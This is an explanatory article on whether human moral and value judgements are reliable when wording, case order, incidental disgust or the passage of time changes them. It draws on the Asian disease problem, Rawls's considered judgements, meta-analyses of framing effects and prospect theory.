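# How reliable human value judgements are under framing and distortion

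## Value judgements, frames and what reliable means

A value judgement is a verdict that something is right, wrong, better, worse or worth choosing. Moral philosophers test their theories against such judgements, and doctors and public officials act on them. Psychologists have known since the early 1980s that describing the same case differently can change people's verdicts about it. How much trust these verdicts deserve is a question for moral psychology, ethics and metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true.

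The standard example is the disease problem. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. Each student chose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble. One group of 152 students saw the results described as lives saved, and another group of 155 saw them described as deaths.

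| | Worded as lives saved | Worded as deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sure programme | "200 people will be saved" (72% chose it) | "400 people will die" (22% chose it) |
| Gamble | 1/3 probability of saving all 600, 2/3 probability of saving nobody (28%) | 1/3 probability that nobody dies, 2/3 probability that all 600 die (78%) |

Both columns describe the same two programmes. If 200 of the 600 live, then 400 die, so the sure programme has the same result in both. In the gamble, a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody is a two-in-three chance that all 600 die. The gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the sure programme. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) go through the same equivalences and conclude that anyone who favours the sure programme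 in the first wording should favour it in the second, unless the programmes differ in some morally relevant way. If the students had done that, about the same share of each group would have chosen the sure programme, but the share was 50 percentage points lower with the second wording. Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal among university faculty and physicians.

### Frames and intuitions

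Tversky and Kahneman used "decision frame" for the chooser's conception of the acts, outcomes and chances involved, which depends partly on the wording and partly on the chooser's norms and habits. Moral psychologists more often use "frame" for a way of presenting a case that changes none of its morally relevant facts. A framing effect, in this sense, is a change of judgement that the frame alone causes. The disease problem uses valence framing, which describes the same outcome in positive or negative terms. McDonald and colleagues also use "framing effect" for changes of judgement caused by the order of the cases or by the judge's surroundings, such as a bad smell in the room.

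Calling a difference a mere frame is itself a small moral judgement that the difference could not bear on the right answer. Often nobody would dispute that judgement. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, describes a runaway trolley that will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A person who thinks it wrong to divert the trolley has to think it equally wrong when the speaker describes the scene in a Scottish accent. Differences in wording are harder to judge, because logically equivalent sentences may still suggest different things to a listener, and critics of framing research have argued that some supposedly equivalent frames do.

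A framing effect can change how strongly people hold a moral judgement without reversing it. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that such effects are also a problem for moral philosophy, even if frames mostly leave people's moral intuitions unchanged.

Here, an intuition is a judgement that a person does not infer from other beliefs. For example, someone who reads about a man tormenting a cat for fun judges it wrong without working that out from a principle. Some philosophers reserve the word for how things seem to a person before they form a belief. McDonald and colleagues note that the experiments cannot separate a seeming from a belief, so they use "moral judgements" instead of "intuitions" to describe what the studies measure.

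### Rawls's considered judgements

One natural response to the disease problem is that students answering a brief questionnaire in a classroom were not thinking very hard, so no ethical theory should rest on their answers. The philosopher John Rawls had already tried to specify which judgements a theory should rest on in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), and he began by defining a competent judge. Such a person has at least normal intelligence, knows ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case, will reconsider an opinion when given reasons, tries to allow for his own prejudices, and can weigh other people's interests as if they were his own. Rawls deliberately kept moral conclusions out of this definition. He wanted to learn from what competent judges conclude, and he could not have done so if he had defined them as people who agree with certain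 principles.

He then set seven conditions on the judgement itself:

- The judge will not suffer for the verdict, whichever way it goes. This keeps out fear.
- The judge does not stand to gain from it personally, which keeps out partiality.
- The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably not an especially hard one, and of a kind likely to come up in ordinary life. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases altogether, because he wanted judgements on problems that people know and have had a chance to think about.
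- The judge has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side. Without the facts, a just decision is a matter of luck.
- The judge feels certain. Rawls called this feeling certitude, to keep it apart from certainty, which is a relation between a proposition and its evidence. The condition screens out verdicts that seem confused even to the people who give them.
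- The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have by and large decided similar cases the same way. Where competent people disagree, Rawls thought it unreasonable to have any confidence that a judgement is correct.
- The judge does not reach the verdict by deliberately applying ethical principles. Rawls meant to test principles against these judgements, and a verdict that someone has derived from a principle is no test of it. He called such judgements intuitive, and added that he did not mean impulsive: they may follow a long inquiry into the facts.

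The students' answers to the disease problem fail more than one condition of this test. The case is hypothetical, and nobody in it got a hearing. The stability condition alone also seems to exclude the answers. Rawls counted two cases as similar when the relevant facts and the competing interests are similar, and the two wordings of the disease problem have the same facts and interests. If competent judges split as the students did, their answers would not be considered judgements under the 1951 definition, which already requires a good deal of resistance to framing.

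*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999, first published in 1971) gives a shorter list of conditions than Rawls had given twenty years earlier. It sets aside judgements that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. The remaining judgements come from someone with the ability, opportunity and desire to decide correctly. These requirements guard against incapacity, agitation and self-interest, but none of them concerns wording. Two calm students with nothing at stake could satisfy them all and still confidently disagree, one preferring the sure programme after reading about lives saved and the other choosing the gamble after reading about deaths. Rawls expected considered judgements to contain some irregularities and distortions even under good conditions. He left their correction to reflective equilibrium,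 the state a person reaches by revising judgements and principles until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* says more bluntly that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to decide well and still be grossly mistaken, with full confidence.

Philosophers disagree about how considered judgements relate to intuitions. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, treats considered judgements as the intuitions that remain after a person discards those of doubtful reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes the two because a considered judgement may rest on inference. The difference matters when drawing conclusions about ethics from framing experiments, because evidence that wording changes the quick answers people give without inference does not necessarily apply to judgements they reach by reasoning.

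### Stable, consistent and correct

"Reliable" has several meanings in this literature, and evidence of reliability in one sense can be worthless in another.

Psychologists often call a judgement reliable if people give the same answer again later. To measure this, they ask the same people the same questions twice and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores, which is called test-retest reliability. The correlation is near 1 when people keep their positions relative to one another, and near 0 when the first answers don't help predict the second. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that a low correlation need not worry a philosopher if people changed their minds for good reasons between the two tests.

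Giving the same answer across frames is different from giving the same answer over time. A man might pick the sure programme every Monday, when he reads the lives-saved wording, and the gamble every Tuesday, when he reads the deaths wording. His answer to each wording never changes, but his choice between the two programmes depends entirely on the wording.

Reliability can also mean correctness. In this sense, a way of forming moral judgements is reliable if it mostly gets them right. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong uses this sense when he argues that framing effects leave moral intuitions in need of independent support. Nobody can measure this kind of reliability directly because, as Demaree-Cotton observes, there is no broad agreement on which moral claims are true.

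Inconsistency can reveal errors in value judgements even when there are no agreed answers to check them against. If someone believes that diverting the trolley is wrong and also believes that it is not wrong, one of those beliefs is false, and an observer can know this without having a view on trolleys. Framing effects are a less obvious case, because a person who sees only one wording forms only one of the two beliefs. Demaree-Cotton argues that the inconsistency is between what the person believes and what they would have believed under the other wording. Someone who calls the act wrong under one wording is committed to its being wrong under every equivalent wording. If another wording would have led them to call it permissible, their way of forming the belief produces a false belief under at least one of the two.

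Which one, the inconsistency cannot tell her. Tversky and Kahneman compare a traveller who sees two peaks swap their apparent heights as the road bends. The traveller can conclude that some of the impressions were wrong without ever learning the true heights. Occasionally a second look does settle the matter. In another of their problems people faced two choices at once:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000;
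- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000.

Of 150 respondents, 73% chose the sure gain and the risky loss. Together these give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The pair that only 3% chose gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is better by $10 whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 86 other people the two combined gambles, all of them picked the better one. The disease problem can't be settled this way, because neither programme is better in every outcome, and Tversky and Kahneman concede that it is not obvious which preference a person should give up.

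Outside information can help in other cases. If a woman condemns an act while furious and excuses it when calm, Rawls's conditions favour the calm verdict. They help much less when both verdicts come from calm people with nothing to gain.

The proof of error also requires the two verdicts to be incompatible. "The sure programme is better" and "the gamble is better" cannot both be true, but both are false if the programmes are equally good. A student who thought them equally good could let the wording decide the choice without making a mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked which programme people would favour, and that choice alone does not show whether someone thought one programme was better or was just breaking a tie.

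Consistency is only weak evidence of correctness. One person may choose the sure programme under both wordings while another chooses the gamble under both. Both are consistent, but if each believes his own choice is better, they cannot both be right. A lifelong bigot may also be perfectly consistent. Tversky and Kahneman remark that modern theorists of rational choice adopted coherence as their only criterion to avoid the difficult problem of justifying values, and that they tell people to remove their inconsistencies without telling them how.

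The meaning of "correct" depends on metaethics. A moral realist holds that some answers are correct regardless of what anyone thinks. For the realist, the comparison with mountains fits closely, because there is a fact about how the two programmes compare, and a person whose ranking changes with the wording gets that fact wrong at least some of the time.

Other philosophers hold that values depend on people's attitudes, so a verdict is correct when it fits what a person or community values. Framing effects make this standard hard to apply, because the same person has, or would have, conflicting attitudes to one programme under different wordings. On the simplest version of the view, both verdicts are correct, each at the time the person gives it. But then rewording the description can make the sure programme worse, and Tversky and Kahneman think people would want their preferences not to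 depend on the frame. Anyone who wants to avoid that result and still tie values to attitudes has to say which attitudes count, perhaps those a person would keep under better conditions.

Rawls tried to stay out of this dispute. He wrote in 1951 that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether a reasonable method exists for validating moral rules and decisions, not on whether emotions cause moral judgements or whether values exist as entities. R. M. Hare and Peter Singer still accused him of subjectivism. O'Neil replies in *On Rawls' Justification Procedure* that objectivity in ethics, as in science, requires only a rational procedure for justifying principles. If that is right, a judgement can count as correct without a realist's moral facts, but the procedure then has to deal with judgements that change with the framing.

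### How experiments measure a framing effect

The disease problem had a between-subjects design, in which different people see each frame. This prevents participants from noticing that the two questions describe the same choice and adjusting their second answer to match, but it also means the experimenter never sees anybody switch. If the two groups were alike and the percentages are treated as exact, it could be that 22% of people always choose the sure programme, 28% always gamble and 50% switch in the direction Tversky and Kahneman described. It could also be that nobody always chooses the sure programme, 72% switch in that direction, 22% switch in the opposite direction and 6% always gamble. The share of people whose choice depends on the wording could therefore lie anywhere from 50% to 94%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subjects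 designs alone cannot accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects.

In a within-subjects design, the same people see both frames, so researchers can see which individuals switch their answers. But people may recognise the case and repeat their earlier answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave the same people the same dilemmas about a week apart, and changed the characters' names between sessions to make recognition less likely. Of the 109 articles on valence framing that McDonald and colleagues collected, only 19 used within-subjects designs, while 86 used between-subjects designs.

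Some studies record a choice between two options and others a rating on a scale, so to combine them researchers convert the results to a common unit, the effect size d. For a between-subjects study, d is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a d of 0.5 means that the frame moved the average by 0.75 points. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

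If choosing the sure programme counts as 1 and the gamble as 0, the effect size (d) in the original classroom result is about 1.2. According to McDonald and colleagues, the published between-subjects studies that reused the problem unmodified average 0.55, before any correction for small, unpublished studies with weak results. With answers split about evenly overall, 0.55 corresponds to a gap of roughly 25 percentage points, about half the original 50-point drop.

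In a within-subjects study, d is the average change per person divided by the standard deviation of those changes, not the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose a frame moves people by half a point on average, the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.5. The between-subjects formula gives 0.33 and the within-subjects formula gives 1.0 for the same shift. McDonald and colleagues therefore analyse the two kinds of study separately, and warn against reading a larger within-subjects figure as a larger framing effect.

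## How far wording, order, surroundings and time move moral judgements

The 50-point swing in the disease problem came from one puzzle and students at two universities, so it could be unusual. To find out, McDonald and colleagues gathered the published experiments on the valence framing of moral choices. They found 3,613 articles and kept 109, which report 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. They counted a decision about someone else's medical treatment as a moral judgement, but not a decision about one's own. They also excluded experiments whose two versions differed in the facts, such as the number of workers on a trolley track.

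### Wording

In the between-subjects experiments, the average effect (d) was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 0.57. If people split about evenly overall, that is a gap of roughly 24 percentage points between the two wordings. The within-subjects experiments averaged 0.67, but on a different scale.

Results varied widely around the average. McDonald and colleagues estimate that about 80% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. They estimate that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.32. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.1. This means that positive or negative wording hardly changes people's judgements of some moral cases, but changes their judgements of others twice as much as average.

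Most of the features that McDonald and colleagues checked did not explain the variation. The average effect was 0.52 for students and 0.46 for other adults, a difference that chance could easily produce. It was 0.50 for both online and in-person experiments. It was 0.51 for cases with human lives at risk and 0.43 for other moral cases, and that difference could also be chance. The team had planned to look at sex as well, but 39% of the results came from studies that did not report how many men and women took part.

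One comparison did show a difference. The unmodified disease problem had an average of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for all the other experiments. But most of those others were variants of the same problem, with a different catastrophe or number of lives, and their average was almost exactly the same as the original's. The lower overall average must therefore come mainly from the remaining 36 results, which used other moral cases. Their average was probably around 0.3, but this is a rough estimate from simple arithmetic, whereas the analysis gave more weight to the more precise results.

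The disease problem and its variants supply 207 of the 243 between-subjects results, or about 85%. The pooled figure is therefore a good guide to how wording affects a choice between a sure rescue and a gamble, but a much weaker one to how it affects judgements about lying, stealing or punishment.

The average of 0.50 may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish experiments that find a clear effect than ones that find little. McDonald and colleagues looked for signs of this bias with a funnel plot, which shows each result as a dot, further right the larger its effect and higher up the more precise it is. Large studies sit near the top, close to the average, while small studies scatter widely at the bottom. If journals published everything, small studies would fall to the left of the average about as often as to the right.

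The bottom left of this plot was nearly empty, so small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing. Egger's test, a statistical check for this pattern, confirmed that the less precise studies reported larger effects than chance would explain. Many dots also lay along the 5% threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals selected which results to publish, or that some researchers adjusted their analyses, knowingly or not, until the result crossed the threshold.

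To correct for the gap they used a method called trim-and-fill. It works roughly like this:

1. Remove the most extreme results on the crowded side of the funnel until what remains is symmetrical.
2. Take the average of the remaining results as the new centre.
3. Put the removed results back, and add an invented mirror image of each one on the other side of the centre.
4. Calculate the average again, counting the invented results with the real ones.

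In this case the method added 93 invented results to the 243 real ones, and the average fell from 0.50 to 0.22, which reduces the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 11.

The corrected figure depends on the assumption that the funnel is lopsided because studies are missing. Small studies might instead have found larger effects because their designers picked cases that respond strongly to wording, in which case nothing is missing and the correction goes too far. If researchers adjusted their analyses to reach significance, the published numbers are themselves wrong, and adding mirror-image studies does not correct them. The confidence interval around 0.22, from 0.16 to 0.28, doesn't include these uncertainties. McDonald and colleagues conclude that the effect is between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation, which seems a fair reading.

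Some researchers ask whether an act is wrong, others whether it is forbidden, inappropriate or blameworthy, and some add "morally". O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested whether this choice matters. They gave 740 people in the United States 15 short cases, including trolley cases, incest, a stolen wallet, lies and drunk driving. Each person saw the same word throughout and rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with statements such as "turning the train was wrong".

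The choice of word made little difference. Averaged over all 15 cases, people rated the acts 5.81 for "wrong", 5.80 for "inappropriate", 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.45 for "blameworthy". Adding "morally" lowered the average from 5.76 to 5.57. The largest shifts were for victimless taboos and disgusting ways of eating. People rated disgusting eating 4.09 without "morally" and 3.37 with it. Even these shifts did not move the averages across the midpoint between condemning an act and not condemning it.

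Even larger shifts would not prove anyone inconsistent, because "wrong" and "blameworthy" mean different things. A person can sensibly think that a frightened driver did something wrong but does not deserve blame. The result is useful mainly because it allows comparisons between experiments that used different words. O'Hara and colleagues caution that their design may have hidden some effects of wording, because everyone judged a long series of very different cases, with the groups of cases always in the same order.

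### The order of cases

Most research on order uses two versions of the trolley case. In Switch, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and the choice is whether to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which stops the trolley but kills him. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the man.

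McDonald and colleagues trace the research on order to a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill. That study also found that more people would act in trolley cases when the wording mentioned the lives saved than when it mentioned killing. Later experiments found that order works mostly in one direction. In 2008 Lanteri and colleagues reported that 94% of people found the act in Switch acceptable when they judged it first, but only 78% did after judging Footbridge. Judging Switch first barely changed opinions of Footbridge. Wiegmann and colleagues found a similar one-way effect in 2012, though with small samples.

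The wording experiment by O’Hara and colleagues adds a larger sample. Its participants judged three trolley cases, either starting with the side track and ending with the footbridge or the other way round. The case in the middle was Loop, in which the side track curves back to the main line, so that the trolley stops only because it hits the man. Averaging the published scores across all the wordings gives the following picture, with higher numbers meaning stronger disapproval:

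| Case | Side track first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| Side track | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Loop | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Footbridge | 5.1 | 5.5 |

Changing the order of the cases moved ratings of the side-track case by a full point and ratings of Loop by almost two. No change of adjective had nearly as large an effect. Loop is especially clear evidence because everyone judged it second, and only the case before it differed. People thought Loop was about as acceptable as the side track if they had just considered turning a switch, but nearly as bad as the footbridge if they had just considered pushing a man to his death.

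Courts decide similar cases one after another, and earlier decisions can bind later ones. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, therefore asked members of the British public to judge pairs of legal cases. Three of their five experiments, with about 700 people in all, tested the effect of case order.

In one experiment, 199 people played a judge deciding whether a patient could lawfully kill himself on hospital premises so that two other people could receive his organs. Each person decided two cases, one where the patient had multiple sclerosis and one where he had long-term depression. Of those who decided the multiple sclerosis case first, 62% granted the application, compared with 39% of those who decided it second. Decisions in the depression case were much steadier, with most people refusing the application in either position, though the share granting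 it fell from 21% when it came first to 9% when it came second.

The other two experiments used a shipwreck story loosely based on an English murder trial of sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy. In one version, the captain and mate secretly choose the apprentice and kill him while he sleeps. In the other, all three men draw lots, the captain loses, and he lets the others kill him. In both experiments, 71% of people who judged the apprentice's killing without seeing the lottery version found the killers guilty. After reading the lottery version, 82% voted guilty in one experiment and 92% in the other. The increase to 82% was just short of statistical significance, but ratings of how reasonable the defence was fell clearly in that experiment, from 51.5 to 36.2 out of 100.

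Judging Footbridge first makes people judge Switch more like Footbridge, but judging the lottery first made people judge the secret killing less like the lottery. So researchers can't assume that judging two cases in sequence will bring the verdicts closer together. The participants had little insight into this effect. In the first shipwreck experiment, 61% said that the earlier case had not affected their answer to the later one.

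The shipwreck result may not be a framing effect. Someone who reads about sailors drawing lots learns that there was a fairer way to choose, which is morally relevant to what the captain and mate did, so the harsher verdict could be the better-informed one. Troop and Lagnado tested part of this idea by having a prosecutor tell some jurors that the men could have drawn lots. Of those jurors, 75% voted guilty, hardly more than the 71% who heard nothing about lots. The information alone therefore does not seem to explain the change, though a sentence from a prosecutor may not make the alternative as vivid as deciding a whole case about it. Seeing two cases one after the other also encourages people to compare them, much as joint evaluation of two options does.

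The order of the facts within a case also affects moral judgements, but much less. Leloup, Meert and Samson (2018), in *Moral Judgments Depend on Information Presentation*, analysed the answers of 37 student volunteers who read 64 everyday stories. In one, Steve puts a heavy box on a shelf above Nathan. Some versions mention first whether Steve expected the shelf to break and then whether it did, while others reverse the order. The students then had four seconds to assign a punishment from 0 to 6.

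The fact presented last counted slightly more. When a harmful intention came last, the average punishment was 3.86, against 3.74 when it came first. When a harmless outcome came last, the average was 1.69, against 1.86 when it came first. These differences were statistically significant but less than a fifth of a point, while the difference between meaning and not meaning harm was almost three points. In another experiment, Leloup and colleagues varied whether they first asked how wrong the act was or how much to punish it. The order affected the answers about punishment but not those about wrongness.

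None of the work described here combines the order experiments in a meta-analysis, as was done for wording, so there is no single average to compare with 0.50 or 0.22. Experiments have repeatedly found the one-way effect on Switch. It is much less clear how often other pairs of cases behave the same way, since researchers usually choose pairs they expect to interact. All these participants were lay people, but order also affects philosophers' answers.

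### Smells, dirt and disgust

Wording and order are at least part of how people learn about a case, whereas a bad smell in the room has nothing to do with it. If smells change verdicts, moral judgement is open to influence from almost anywhere, and several well-known experiments in the 2000s seemed to show that it is.

In 2005 Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a flash of disgust when they read an ordinary word, such as "often". These people condemned wrongdoing more strongly when the description contained the word. In 2008 Schnall and colleagues exposed participants to a foul smell, a filthy desk or a revolting film clip. The disgusted participants judged more harshly, although in the desk and film experiments only those who pay close attention to their own bodily sensations did so. In another experiment that year, washing one's hands after the film made judgements milder. In 2011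 Eskine and colleagues reported that a bitter drink made people judge more severely.

Some psychologists took these experiments as support for the view that emotion drives moral judgement and that reasoning mostly comes afterwards to justify it. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) collected 51 experiments, with 5,102 participants in total, in which the source of disgust had nothing to do with the act that people judged. Unlike McDonald and colleagues, they also asked researchers for unpublished work, and 20 of the 51 experiments were unpublished.

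Overall, disgust made judgements slightly harsher, with a d of 0.11. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which is close to zero. Landy and Goodwin then applied trim-and-fill, a correction for publication bias, to the published results. It added 10 estimated results to the 31 real ones, and the average fell to −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

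After the same correction, a real effect remained in the research on wording but not in the research on disgust. The unpublished experiments strengthen the conclusion about disgust, because they are actual results and point the same way as the hypothetical ones the correction added. Landy and Goodwin also argue that even the estimate of 0.11 is best treated as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had features other than disgust that could have made people's judgements harsher.

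Weak manipulations can't explain the missing effect of disgust on moral judgements, because in nearly all the experiments the researchers had checked that people felt disgusted. The effect looked strongest when the disgust came from a taste or a smell, so these may still have a small influence. But another group that tried a foul spray found no effect on judgements.

Direct replications have also failed. In 2014 Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan repeated the hand-washing experiment with enough people to have a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Those who washed their hands judged just as severely as those who didn't. In 2016 Johnson and colleagues reported another study that found no effect of disgust. The claims that a dirty desk makes people stern and that clean hands make them lenient have not held up, so they are not good evidence that moral judgements are unreliable.

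There is better evidence for a different claim about disgust, that people who are easily disgusted tend to judge more harshly. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23, which means that proneness to disgust is associated with about 5% of the variation in severity. Since both are lasting traits, this doesn't show that a passing feeling can change a verdict. Landy and Goodwin suggest that the influence could even run the other way, because someone with strict standards may notice other people's dirt and bad manners more often, and so feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism might also contribute to both.

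Landy and Goodwin looked only at disgust, and failure there does not settle whether tiredness, alcohol, anger or the presence of other people affects moral judgements. Separate experiments have tested each of these.

### A week later

People may also change their answers when the wording, the order and the facts all stay the same. To measure how often, a 2022 study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. Each person saw them in the same order both times. In every dilemma, one person had to die for five to live. Participants rated whether the agent should sacrifice the one on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning "neither".

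The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66 on average, with a range of 0.55 to 0.74 across the dilemmas. This is close to the 0.70 that psychologists often treat as good enough for a questionnaire. It is also in line with other tests of moral opinion. People's agreement with general moral statements, for instance, correlated at 0.68 to 0.82 in one study and 0.46 to 0.75 in another. Judgements about killing one to save five do not seem unusually unstable.

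A correlation of 0.66 is hard to translate into verdicts, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also counted changes:

- On average, 49% of people changed their rating of a given dilemma, by about two points when they did.
- 14% crossed the midpoint, from saying that the agent should act to saying that he should not, or the reverse. The figure ranged from 8% to 20% across the dilemmas.
- Another 6% moved onto the midpoint, and 5% moved off it.

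Many of the 49% were only changes in how strongly people held a view, and small changes of that kind are not a serious concern. The 14% that crossed the midpoint are harder to attribute to careless use of the scale, because they moved by an average of 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. Just over half the participants reversed themselves at least once, usually on only one or two dilemmas, so a small group of erratic people can't account for the result.

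Because participants could have thought the problems over in a week, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited them back for a third round about a week after the second. They used the answers of 241 participants to test whether people had changed their judgements for a reason.

The main test was whether changes lasted. A person who finds a good argument against pushing the man should normally still be against it the following week. Instead, people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. Those who had changed their verdict had about five times the odds of changing it again. We would expect this if some people had no settled view of a dilemma and answered differently from week to week.

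The researchers also asked participants whether thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them. Only 16% said it had, and those people accounted for 19% of the changes of verdict between the first two rounds. People who scored high on open-minded thinking did not change their verdicts more often than others. Tests of how much people enjoy thinking, and of how well they resist tempting wrong answers, predicted changes only weakly and in opposite directions.

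None of these tests is decisive. People are often wrong about why they changed their minds, and one of the questionnaires was too short to measure its trait well. An argument might also make someone less confident without settling them on a new view, and that person could go back and forth for good reasons. But the three tests gave consistent results, and together they make it unlikely that reflection produced most of the changes.

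A similar pattern appears when the choices are closer to real policy. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating six of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people made their usual choice about 99% of the time for pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but 86% to 88% of the time for pairs where opinion was divided.

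Instability over time also affects how to interpret experiments on wording. Suppose a researcher shows people the lives-saved wording one week and the deaths wording the next, and 20% of them switch. If their answers are about as unstable as those in the trolley-style dilemmas, perhaps 14% would have switched even with the same wording, so the change of wording wouldn't explain the full 20%.

The effects of the four kinds of change are not all measured in the same unit, so the table below should not be read as a ranking. For example, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations measures how far judgements moved on average, while a 14% reversal rate measures how often they reversed.

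| What changes | Evidence | Size of the change | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording (lives saved or lives lost) | 146 experiments, 49,564 people, mostly between-subjects | d of 0.50, or 0.22 after correction for missing studies | The effect is well established, but its size is uncertain and most results come from the disease problem |
| Order of cases | Separate experiments, mostly with tens or hundreds of people | Approval of Switch fell from 94% to 78% after Footbridge; verdicts in the most affected legal cases moved by 11 to 24 percentage points | The effect on Switch recurs, while other pairs of cases can move in the opposite direction |
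| Surroundings (unrelated disgust) | 51 experiments, 5,102 people | d of 0.11, or −0.01 after correction | Little reason to believe in an effect; the hand-washing result failed a strong repeat |
| Time (about a week) | 288 people, six dilemmas, same people twice | 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint | One careful study of hypothetical dilemmas, with similar results for disputed kidney choices |

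## Why a different description produces a different judgement

The wording and order of cases change moral judgements, but a dirty desk or a bad smell apparently does not. An explanation of framing effects should account for this difference. Psychologists and philosophers have offered four main explanations, and they disagree about whether a person whose judgement changes with the wording has made a mistake.

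### Gains, losses and the starting point

Tversky and Kahneman explained the disease problem with prospect theory, their 1979 account of choice under risk. Standard decision theory assumes that people value final results, in this case how many of the 600 are alive. According to prospect theory, people value changes from a reference point, and wording can move that point. "200 people will be saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths, so the result is a gain of 200 lives. "400 people will die" encourages them to start from no deaths, so the same result is a loss of 400.

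A value function then turns gains and losses into subjective worth. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives it with the typical figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

- for a gain of x, the value is x⁰·⁸⁸ (x to the power 0.88);
- for a loss of x, the value is −2.25 × x⁰·⁸⁸.

Because the power is below 1, each further life counts for slightly less than the one before. Saving 600 people is worth about 2.6 times as much as saving 200, instead of three times. The factor of 2.25 gives a loss more than twice the weight of an equal gain, which psychologists call loss aversion. Applied to the disease problem, the function gives these values:

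| | Sure programme | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Worded as lives saved | 200⁰·⁸⁸ = 105.9 | 1/3 × 600⁰·⁸⁸ = 92.8 |
| Worded as deaths | −2.25 × 400⁰·⁸⁸ = −438.5 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600⁰·⁸⁸) = −417.7 |

The sure programme is worth more in the first row, and the gamble is less bad in the second, which is the reversal that Tversky and Kahneman found. Loss aversion contributes nothing to it. The 2.25 multiplies both entries in the second row, so their order would be the same without it, and the bend in the curve does all the work. (The full theory also replaces the stated probabilities with weights, which this calculation leaves out.)

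Experiments with starlings provide some of the best evidence that reference points matter. In 2002 Marsh and Kacelnik trained starlings to expect either one food pellet or seven. They then offered each bird a choice between four pellets for certain and an even chance of two or six. Every outcome was a gain for the birds expecting one pellet and a loss for those expecting seven. Kühberger reports that the starlings showed a framing effect comparable to the human one, even though they received no verbal description of the options.

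Prospect theory fits the details of the human experiments less well. In 2013 Kühberger and Gradl had people evaluate the options one at a time, and the wording changed their opinion of the sure option but hardly affected their opinion of the gamble. The theory predicts a change in both, since the gamble's calculated value falls from 92.8 when the results are described as lives saved to −417.7 when they are described as deaths. One difference between the options is that the usual description of the sure one, "200 people will be saved", doesn't mention the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble includes both possible results.

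*Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) tested how much these omissions matter. DeKay asked 1,697 American adults to choose between a sure option and a gamble in four situations: a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Each person saw one kind of wording throughout, and the descriptions mentioned the good part of a result, the bad part or both. The table shows some of the combinations, using the familiar example of 600 lives.

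| What the descriptions mention | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual version: half of the sure result, all of the gamble | 24% | 48% | +24 points |
| All of both options | 25% | 35% | +10 |
| "200 are saved" or "400 die", against only the gamble's chance that none are saved or none die | 11% | 82% | +71 |
| "200 are saved" or "400 die", against only the gamble's chance that 600 are saved or 600 die | 37% | 30% | −7 |
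| "400 are not saved" or "200 do not die", against all of the gamble | 35% | 26% | −10 |

The effects in the last column range from a very large one to a small one in the opposite direction. They should be roughly constant if "saved" and "die" only set the reference point. DeKay points out that prospect theory does not specify how people treat a phrase such as "400 people will not be saved", or what they infer when a description leaves out half of a result.

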